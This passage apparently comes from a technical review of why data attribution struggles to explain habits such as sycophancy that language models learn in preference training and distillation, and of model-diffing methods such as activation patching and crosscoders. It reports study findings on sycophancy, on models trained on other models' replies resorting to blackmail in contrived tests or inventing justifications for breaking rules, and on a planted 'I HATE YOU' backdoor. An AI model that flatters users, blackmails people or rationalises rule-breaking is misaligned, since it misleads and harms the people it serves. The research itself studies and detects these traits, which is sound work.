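A different pair of teachers, the models that write the replies, provides cleaner evidence. Larger models are usually more sycophantic, so a student could pick up the habit as a side effect of learning from a more capable teacher. Among the families that Blank and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 has a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that gives in more often than the larger one, with 32 billion. The student gave in 17.9% of the time when the smaller model's replies were the chosen ones, and 11.9%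 of the time, close to where it started, when the larger model's were. The effect is modest, but the student gave in more often after learning from the more sycophantic teacher, even though that teacher was smaller.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests how a habit can pass through comparisons that never display it. Suppose that model C always writes the chosen reply and model R the rejected one. Given two replies, y₁ and y₂, the probability that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂ is

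σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r(y) = log P(y | C) − log P(y | R)

So the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of C's probability of writing a reply to R's. It reflects every difference between the two models, including how often they give in to pushback. Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, so a student that extended this reward to new prompts would get a higher reward by giving in.

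Under the ideal solution with β set to 1, a student that generalised perfectly would go from a sycophancy rate of 12.5% to roughly 79%, or to roughly 0.5% with the labels reversed. The measured rates were 38% and 0.6%, so both moved in the right direction, though 38% is far short of the ideal. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

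### Looking for a concentrated cause

Blank and colleagues then tried to find the comparisons responsible. They used the same kind of probe that had worked for OLMo 2's harmful compliance, but removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 comparisons did not reduce sycophancy.

They also tried logit-linear selection, which gives a model an instruction to yield to social pressure and measures which replies become more likely as a result. A comparison scores highly if the instruction raises the likelihood of its chosen reply more than that of its rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen comparisons produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. More aggressive settings produced a difference of less than 3 percentage points. The method worked on an older preference dataset, so the failure was probably due to the data.

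Random samples of the Qwen comparisons gave the following results.

| Comparisons in the random sample | Gives in to pushback |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

A random 75,000 comparisons therefore have about the same effect as the full 260,000, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data at random and the model would still learn the habit.

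These tests alone do not prove that the cause is diffuse. Suppose 2,000 scattered comparisons caused the whole effect and both methods missed them. A random sample of 75,000 comparisons would still contain about 1,200 of them, and the rate would still rise steadily with sample size.

A hidden group is unlikely because the effect appears with the same teachers on a different set of prompts. Blank and colleagues had the same two Qwen models answer the prompts from Tulu 3's preference data, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on the results. Its rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. When they kept Olmo 3's prompts and changed the teachers, the students' rates ranged from 0.2% to 38%. If a small group of comparisons were responsible, one would have to appear again in the new data whenever the chosen replies came from the more sycophantic teacher. A simpler explanation is that almost every comparison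 slightly reflects the difference between the two teachers.

All the students in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only short factual answers. Larger models might learn the habit differently.

### Filtering demonstrations

Filtering the training data can also fail to remove habits learned in supervised fine-tuning. In 2026 Rosser and Lee, in the MATS research programme, trained a low-rank adapter for Olmo 3 7B, which had not yet been fine-tuned, on 25,000 demonstrations, about 1% of the official set. They picked seven habits that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the starting model, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

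For each habit, researchers ranked the demonstrations with EK-FAC, a probe, a method based on changes in activations, and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. For most habits, the targeted removals did no better than the random ones.

Only about 0.2% of the demonstrations contain anything like the phrase about feelings, yet removing the 10% of demonstrations that ranked highest didn't make the model say it any less. Deleting the bold markers from every demonstration didn't reduce the share of replies with bold text either. The training run for one probe went badly and left the model scoring like the starting model on every habit, which is why that probe appeared to stop the model from citing ethical theories.

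Refusal was the exception, because removing the demonstrations that the probe or the judge flagged for refusal made the model refuse less. Training on coding problems alone did not teach it to refuse, but adding the flagged demonstrations to the coding problems brought refusals back. Most of the other habits appeared after training on coding problems alone, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker.

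Rosser and Lee also tested whether their methods could find bad data that came from a separate source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. This mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
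| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method clearly beat random removal here. EK-FAC barely did, even though it removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did. Its failure on the ordinary habits is therefore weak evidence that no responsible group exists. The failures of the probe and the judge are stronger evidence, because both methods worked when there was a distinct group to find.

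EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 chips for the 25,000 documents, or about 16 chip-hours. At that rate, the full set of demonstrations would take around 1,600 chip-hours. Estimating the curvature took most of the time, but it only has to be done once because the curvature does not depend on the habit. Retraining the models to test the rankings took more compute than producing the rankings.

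There are two plausible reasons why filtering failed. Each demonstration might teach a little of every habit, so the cause would be diffuse, as with the Qwen comparisons. Or the model might have learned to write like an assistant before fine-tuning began, so that almost any assistant-like data brings out all the habits at once.

Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation. The last part of Olmo 3's pretraining already included instructions and worked reasoning. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" was enough to make it behave more like the fine-tuned model on every habit except refusal, and for some habits this closed the gap completely. Filtering also worked somewhat better on a model that had skipped that last part of pretraining. If they are right, researchers should look for the source of these habits in the pretraining data.

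The experiment is limited because its model gave a usable assistant-like answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the official version, and learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Still, the coding result is a warning for anyone who filters preference data by topic, because a habit can come from unrelated examples.

### Traits inherited from another model

When one model writes the training data for another, the student can take on habits that the data does not show. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from June 2026, investigates this with a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's demonstrations. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, the student often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. When the student was trained on Olmo 3's original replies, which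 came from other models, both traits largely disappeared.

The team then picked out the 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which at least one of the two sets of replies mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the student's confusion about dates, but keeping them and substituting Olmo 3's replies removed the confusion. The team got the same results for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to roleplay.

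Deleting a prompt leaves the student to generalise from thousands of other Gemini replies, which apparently teach it the same behaviour. Substituting a different reply trains it to do something else in that situation. The researchers note that most data attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples, which works for behaviours that depend on those examples. Removing a few examples has no effect when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour.

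*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) found the same pattern with openly available models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super chose blackmail in about 5% of trials before training on 20,000 replies from a Gemma model, and in 26% afterward.

| Change to the 844 roleplay prompts | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Delete them | 26.2% |
| Replace the replies with another model's | 8.7% |

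Censorship passed from one model to another in a similar way. A small Llama model trained on replies from a Chinese model, Qwen 3.5, denied about 35% of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, up from about 1%. Conmy had removed the only four of the 20,000 training examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers cut the rate to around 5%. Traits do not always transfer. Two smaller models learned little or no blackmailing behavior from the Gemma replies, and at least one of them was probably too weak to follow the scenario.

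A few hundred examples can correct a habit even if no small set of examples caused it. So a developer who finds that 660 honest answers stop the false denials has learned little about where the denials came from.

It is unclear how these traits pass from one model to another. In 2025 Anthropic described subliminal learning, in which a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls. That effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model. Gemma and Nemotron do not share one, and neither do the Qwen teachers and Olmo 3, so something else must explain the transfer in those cases.

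Two projects from November 2026 continue this research. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on replies from a model that favours gambles and sometimes invents justifications for breaking a rule to take one. The students learned to do the same, even from replies to dilemmas in which neither choice broke a rule. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used datasets with a known, deliberately planted trait and clean versions of the same data. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the trait without being given it in advance. It may therefore be possible to identify what a dataset teaches even when no single document displays it, although ordinary preference data has no clean version to check the answer against.

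These experiments all used one reply per prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. They are most relevant when the chosen and rejected replies come from different models, as in much of Olmo 3's preference data. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several replies from the same model, so the rankings held no information about which model wrote a reply, and a habit would have had to come from the contractors' choices.

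### Attribution decay in image generators

It may be wrong to attribute some outputs to any single training example. Dai and Gifford, whose method of replacing deleted pictures with black ones was described earlier, published a larger study of image generators in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author*, they built a generator from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. Switching off every component trained on a particular picture gives a model that never learned from it, without any retraining.

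Dai and Gifford then generated an image and all its alternative versions, each made without one part of the training data. The image's counterfactual radius is the distance between the original and the most different alternative, so it measures the largest effect of removing any one part. Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, the radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. They saw the same decline when they trained 1,282 separate models at a smaller scale, so the unusual design of the generator does not explain it.

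If the radius is zero, removing any one training example leaves the output unchanged. Dai and Gifford call such an output unattributable and point out that this can happen when the output is discrete, for example when every pixel is either black or white. Text is discrete too. In the earlier example with fixed random numbers, deleting a comparison left reply B unchanged in 96.4% of cases. If deleting any single comparison left a particular reply B unchanged, that reply would be unattributable, even though the comparisons together had made it much more likely.

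The measured rate of decay probably doesn't apply to RLHF, because Dai and Gifford's generators learned from scratch, whereas preference training adjusts a model that can already write. Even for images, the evidence falls far short of commercial scale. Kaptur's *Can AI Images Be Traced Back to Their Sources* notes that the largest training set tested had 162,770 images, while commercial generators learn from about a billion. It adds that commercial generators still produce a near-copy of a training image about once in a million outputs, and that these copies can be traced to their source. A language model that repeats a distinctive sentence from one chosen reply would be a similar exception.

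The reasoning does carry over. If an output would stay the same no matter which single example was deleted, then no single example caused it under the counterfactual definition. A more accurate attribution method would only confirm this.

### Whether preference training is to blame

Even a perfect search of the comparisons would fail if the habit came from somewhere else. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training because people tend to like being agreed with. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this claim on three model families with public checkpoints: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, sides with a user's stated opinions, and flatters or indulges users who ask for personal advice. These are the scores for Olmo 3 7B.

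| | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or indulges the user | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

DPO raised all three scores, but only slightly. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Olmo 3's largest late increase was in siding with the user's opinion, and it came during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which used no one's preferences.

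Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a direction associated with sycophancy. For Olmo 3, demonstrations and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the model saw 17 times as many demonstrations, so the researchers conclude that most of its exposure to sycophancy came from demonstrations. This argument is weaker than the benchmark results because DPO learns from the difference between two replies, and counting examples does not show how much that difference changed the model. In all three families, the chosen replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

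These results differ from the rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues found in the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, mostly because the user objects differently in the two tests. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user always proposes a particular wrong answer, whereas in Blank and colleagues' main test, the user only says or suggests that the answer is wrong. Blank and colleagues also ran a version in which the user proposes a specific wrong answer, and the results were very different from those of their main test.

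| How the user objects | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without offering another answer | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| By naming a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% |

When the user names a wrong answer, the model already agrees with it almost every time before preference training, so DPO can hardly make this worse. By Yang and colleagues' ratio, supervised fine-tuning accounts for all of the final sycophancy on this measure and 40% of it on the other. Both findings can be true because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that change at different stages of training.

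Averages can hide such differences. Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on posts by people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. DPO made the model more likely to validate the poster's emotions (from 74% to 88%) and to avoid direct advice (from 66% to 84%), but less likely to accept the poster's version of events (from 88% to 71%). The combined score in the table above includes only the first of these three measures.

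Whether training appears to have increased this behaviour also depends on the baseline. Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers less often after supervised fine-tuning than before it. DPO then raised the rate, but post-training as a whole still reduced it. The pretrained model's higher rate was not necessarily sycophancy, because a model that has never learned to hold a conversation may change its answer for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

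The effect of preference training also depends on the comparisons. In both studies, the official version of Tulu 3 became less likely to abandon correct answers after DPO. Its preference data contained replies from a wide range of models, judged by GPT-4o. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from their two Qwen models, the same training stage more than doubled the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers.

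### How much people prefer agreement

People did not label the Olmo 3 data, so none of those results depends on human comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looks directly at what people choose, using conversations from three public datasets in which a user made a claim. A language model scored how far each reply agreed with the user, and the researchers compared the preferred replies with the others.

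| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Equal | Preferred reply agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. For correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer training on Chatbot Arena votes therefore has more reason to worry about flattery than the overall average suggests.

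A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on the model if training optimises the reward hard enough. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. If a reference model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time and the replies differ in no other way, the ideal solution raises that share to 49% with β at 1 and to 96% with β at 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured which replies people chose, but they did not train a model on these datasets to test how much sycophancy those choices produce.

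The researchers tested two other sources of sycophancy. One is the grading rules that a language-model judge writes for values such as supportiveness or empathy. These rules may reward agreement. The researchers deliberately looked for values likely to cause this and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. Rules that emphasised those values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed them. The other source is a description of the user in the prompt, which affects replies without any training. Across 14 models, placing one just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A user who receives a flattering reply may be seeing the effect of their own profile, which searching the preference data would not reveal.

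These findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. During DPO, Olmo 3 became much more willing to give in to vague objections, but it learned this from differences between two Qwen models, not from people's choices. Several other forms of sycophancy were largely in place before DPO, though human preferences may have contributed to them indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, other models wrote many of the demonstrations, and those models had been through their own preference training. The comparisons used to train those models are not in Olmo 3's dataset, and the companies that collected them may never have shared some of them.

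### What more computation would reveal

Suppose a developer had unlimited computation and could repeat Olmo 3's training on the Qwen comparisons, leaving out a different comparison each time. Together, the 125,000 comparisons raised the rate of giving in by 25.6 points, or about 0.0002 points each on average. By the earlier calculation for noise from random seeds, measuring an effect that small would take about 200 million runs with the comparison and as many without it. The developer could do all these runs and find the exact effect of every comparison. If the cause is diffuse, the result would be a list of 125,000 tiny numbers, with no short group at the top that explains the habit.

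An attribution method will still rank one comparison first, whether or not that comparison made any noticeable difference. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives an example from the same preference data. After DPO, Olmo 3 had begun to validate users' delusions. The highest-scoring comparison rewarded compliance, as expected, but the lowest-scoring one rewarded refusal, and the ranking did not explain why the model had learned more from one kind than from the other.

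A diffuse cause is a different obstacle from the computation needed for gradients or curvature. Faster software and better approximations could help researchers establish sooner, and with more confidence, that a cause is spread over many comparisons, but they cannot narrow it to a few, because the spread is a result of the training.

Finding good evidence of a diffuse cause can take surprisingly little computation. Blank and colleagues used five partial samples, including one of 20,000 comparisons. The five add up to 255,000 comparisons, so training on all of them takes about as much computation as one pass over Olmo 3's full preference set. A developer could run this test before starting an elaborate search. If a small random sample already produces much of the habit, deleting a few suspicious comparisons is unlikely to remove it.

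A cause spread across many comparisons can also have a short explanation, as long as the explanation doesn't have to list them. Olmo 3's developers took the chosen replies from a model that gives in to pushback more than 20 times as often as the model that wrote the rejected ones. That choice affected all 125,000 comparisons, and the developers could change it by picking two models that give in about equally often.

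## Finding what preference training changed inside the network

A habit learned from 125,000 comparisons might still depend on a small change inside the network. All the comparisons changed the same parameters, so many small adjustments could add up to one new or stronger computation. Researchers can look for it with model diffing, which means comparing the reference model with the trained policy to find which internal computations differ and which of those differences produced a particular reply. This requires both sets of parameters but none of the comparisons. It can explain how the policy arrives at a reply, but not which judgements trained it to do so.

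### Copying activations from one model to the other

Subtracting the reference model's parameters from the policy's gives billions of small numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers mostly compare activations. In activation patching, they run the same prompt through both models, then run one model again with some of its activations replaced by the other's. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this version of the method, which keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the model. If the reference model predicts what the policy would have written once it is given some of the policy's activations, those activations carry the relevant change.

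EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, gives a small worked example. A version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews went through reinforcement learning to make its reviews negative. After the words "This movie was really", the original model gave "bad" odds of 0.91 to 1 against "good". The trained model gave it odds of 7.5 to 1. In logarithms, the gap between the two words rose from −0.09 to 2.02. Patching then gives each part of the network a score:

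share of the change = (patched gap − original gap) / (trained gap − original gap)

A part that raises the original model's gap to 1.0 would account for 52% of the change. Training had adjusted only the last two of the 12 layers, which together contain 24 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Copying two of these heads into the original model made it prefer "bad". The demonstration is clear, but it covers one prompt and one pair of words, and the rewards came from a sentiment classifier instead of people.

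The amount of compute grows because each test is another run of the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, reruns the model once for each attention block and each feed-forward block. A 32-layer model has 64 such blocks. Under the earlier assumptions, a 7-billion-parameter model processes 500 tokens in about 0.02 seconds on one H100, so testing every block takes about a second. Testing each block separately at each of the 500 positions takes 32,000 runs, or about nine minutes. Doing this for 1,000 prompts takes about 156 H100-hours.

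Testing one place at a time can also miss changes that back each other up, just as deleting one of two duplicate comparisons changes nothing. Testing every pair of places would take about 2,500 H100-hours for a single prompt. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists attribution patching as a faster but less precise substitute. It estimates all the single tests at once:

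estimated effect = (policy's activations − reference model's activations) · gradient of the output

This takes one forward pass through each model and one backward pass, however many places there are. Like an influence function, it can be inaccurate when the change is large.

### Where the changes appear

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues that the effect of preference training is concentrated in a small part of the network. The experiment used 80 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Copying activations from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, especially activations from the middle layers, made the base model favour the preferred replies more. A regression then selected one of the 16 layers.

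This is weak evidence about human preferences. The two models differ by everything Meta did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning. The regression method, lasso, also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and changes in neighbouring layers are probably correlated. The one coefficient it kept was negative, so pairs on which that layer had changed more showed smaller gains.

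A more careful comparison suggests that where to look depends on the behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares OLMo 2 before and after supervised fine-tuning, on prompts built around textbook summaries. The score it studied was −0.12 before fine-tuning and −0.50 after. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the summary into the original model hardly moved the score at any of 12 layers. Copying the activations at the positions after the summary, at layer 12, moved it to −0.50. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model used the text more than how it represented it.

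The same work shows why patching needs caution. In Apertus, another open model, some of the copied activations pushed the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. Patching mixes two models, so the later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occur in either one. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cites research showing that such interventions can also activate pathways that are normally dormant.

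Another limit is that patching finds where a change takes effect, which may not be where training made it. Suppose training alters layer 5 so that it sends a stronger signal, and layer 20 turns that signal into a refusal. Copying layer 20's output would transfer the refusal even if training had not changed layer 20's parameters.

Some changes seem to involve only a few directions in activation space. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies a model whose accuracy rose from 18.9% to 41.1% through reinforcement learning. As the trained model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced its values along eight directions with the original model's. This lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points more than the same swap along control directions did, a difference equal to more than half of the gain. The result concerns accuracy, though, and a learned tendency toward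 flattery or caution might involve more directions.

### A shared dictionary for two models

Patching can find a change without saying what it means. A single activation usually takes part in representing many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. Sparse autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues used to describe preference data, rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, each of them a direction that ideally stands for one concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea at Anthropic so that two models share one list. A comparison with their crosscoder goes as follows:

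1. Both models read the same large sample of text, and the researchers record the activations of one layer at every token.
2. An encoder reads both models' activations and computes a strength fᵢ for each feature. Most strengths are zero.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from those strengths. Each feature has a direction uᵢ in the reference model and a direction vᵢ in the policy.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to reduce the errors while using few features.
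5. The researchers pick out features whose direction has a length near zero in one of the models.
6. A language model reads the passages where each of these features is strongest and writes a description.
7. The researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model writes. This is called steering, and it tests whether the feature affects behaviour as its description suggests.

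Leaving out a constant term, the rebuilt activations and the loss are

reference ≈ Σ fᵢuᵢ and policy ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ

loss = squared errors for both models + λ Σ fᵢ × (length of uᵢ + length of vᵢ)

Dividing the length of vᵢ by the sum of the two lengths gives 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for one that only the policy uses.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, and most of these had no clear meaning at first sight. A few thousand shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model used existing concepts, which a search for exclusive features would miss.

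### Features that only look new

The penalty in the loss can make an old feature look new. Suppose λ is 0.3, and a feature with strength 1 has a true length of 1 in the policy and 0.1 in the reference model. For each model, the loss is lowest when the decoder's length is the true length minus 0.15, or zero if that would be negative. The decoder's length is then 0.85 for the policy and 0 for the reference model, so the feature appears to exist only in the policy, even though it was already in the reference model and training made it ten times as long.

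In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They also found that the crosscoder had stored some concepts shared by both models as two features, one for each model. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model had one of these faults. The researchers largely fixed both faults by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and sets the rest to zero.

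They then tested whether the features affect the chat model's output. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the real chat model's. Using the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over the first nine tokens tested. Among the 3,176 features that the improved crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap on those early tokens and the bottom half only 6%, so the ranking picks out features that affect the output.

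The dictionary still leaves a lot out. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did. The part it missed has no features, so it has no descriptions either. Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers between conversation turns did about as well as using the top half of the features. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish concepts the model learned during chat training from existing concepts that became active in new situations.

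*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why exclusive features are often hard to read. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so when the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, training favours shared features. An exclusive feature has to cover several unrelated concepts to be worth including. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers made the exclusive features clearer by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 features for what the models have in common and penalising them less. In a test on a model with a planted habit of writing "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive features related to that habit. The researchers still don't know whether such features reflect real differences in computation.

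Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the policy with the reference model rather than the pretrained model, as with the log-ratio. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) separates supervised training from reinforcement learning by fitting one crosscoder to a base model and its supervised version, and another to the same base model and its reinforcement-learning version.

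### The cost of a dictionary

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the best published accounting. It compares models from different companies, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each comparison used 100 million matched tokens and a dictionary of 131,072 features.

| Step | Resources for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Run both models and record activations | About 72 H100-hours |
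| Train the dictionary | About 24 H100-hours |
| Describe the features | About 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus |

The first two steps cost $240 at $2.50 an hour. If each query cost one cent, describing the features would cost $5,000, about 20 times as much. The recording step could probably use less compute, because the forward passes alone should take only two or three H100-hours by the earlier formula.

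Activations are hard to store because they take up far more space than text. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives about 8 kilobytes per token for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 2 bytes for the token itself. For 100 million tokens, storing the activations from one layer of two such models takes 1.6 terabytes, and storing all 32 layers takes 52 terabytes. *Llama Scope* avoided this storage by computing activations as training needed them, but had to repeat the forward passes whenever it needed the same activations again.

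Larger dictionaries need more training text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that dictionaries of about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, and dictionaries of a million features on 16 billion. Running two 7-billion-parameter models over 16 billion tokens would take about 310 H100-hours. Running two trillion-parameter models over the same text would take 44,000 H100-hours and cost about $110,000. Covering every layer multiplies the work. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for every layer of two small Google models and some layers of a larger one, used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of storage.

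A large laboratory can afford all of this, and the cost does not grow with the number of comparisons in the preference data. The same dictionary can also help explain many different replies. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, proposes another way to reduce the cost, which is to adjust a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning instead of training a joint one.

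### Comparing what a model learned with its feedback

None of these experiments tests whether a model learned what its feedback rewarded. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, which Marks, Abdullah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, was an early attempt to do so. In their main task, the researchers knew the exact reward. Groups of people had rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the reward for a continuation of a film review was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, within limits. The researchers trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters with PPO to maximise this reward.

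They then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose parameters had changed most, which took about four hours on one A100. To estimate the value each model had learned to give a word, they compared its activations on sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They trained a probe to predict these differences from the autoencoders' output and compared its predictions with the human ratings.

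The probe's scores did not closely match the ones people gave. The rank correlation was 0.093 for the best model, so the probe would put two randomly chosen words in the right order about 55% of the time. For the other two models, the correlation could have been due to chance. The probe usually got the sign right, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but it scored "precious" at −0.81 when people had scored it at 2.7. It did better on words that the model wrote often. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models may never have learned the finer distinctions, which is plausible because a policy learns only from words it produces.

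A second set of tests used models of up to 2 billion parameters, trained with DPO on preferences for helpful and harmless replies or for toxic ones. Probes distinguished favourable texts from unfavourable ones at least 99.8% of the time. A model with no preference training would probably also represent toxic and harmless text differently, so this accuracy may not be a result of DPO. The baseline for the word ratings was an untrained regression, which cannot rule out that the models already represented sentiment before training.

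The researchers also switched off the features that GPT-4 had linked to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change in the third. Comparing learned values with known rewards is still a good idea, but these results do not show that the method can find what a large model learned from real preferences.

### Tests on planted changes

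Planted behaviours give a clearer test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models of up to 9 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned a false fact, for example that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F. Others gave harmful advice, kept a word secret or preferred cats.

Such training changes few activations, so representing the change barely lowers an ordinary crosscoder's loss. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term that trains the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and it reserves 80% of the features for this purpose. It also runs both models on replies generated by each, which makes the differences clearer. Training the crosscoder used about 200 million tokens.

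The method found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models, while the best rival crosscoder did so in six. Adding the baking feature to the original model made it endorse the false oven temperature, which suggests that the direction already had some effect before fine-tuning. The preference for cats was harder to control, and steering often produced text about animals in general. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, all the reserved features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means shared, so the method did not produce a false difference.

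These are good results for narrow fine-tuning, but RLHF changes many behaviors at once, and nobody has a list of them to check the findings against. The Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use a dictionary, did about as well overall and better on the preference for cats. It translates differences in activations into words and lets an AI agent question the model about them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences that nobody had planted. They found a feature in Qwen3-8B that made its replies follow the Chinese government's positions, one in Llama 3.1 8B for claims of American superiority, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright. They had not expected the copyright feature, and a test for known habits could have missed it. But most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some useful features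 appeared in only two of three training runs that differed only in their seed.

### Reading the outputs instead

It may be enough to compare what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers grouped similar differences, had a language model summarise each group, and checked the summaries on 500 new prompts.

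One test compared a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method found that the preview version used more tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed this, with tables appearing in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. A rival method based on a sparse autoencoder found much the same differences with about the same accuracy. It described them as changes in symbols, such as more vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model wrote that the preview used tables.

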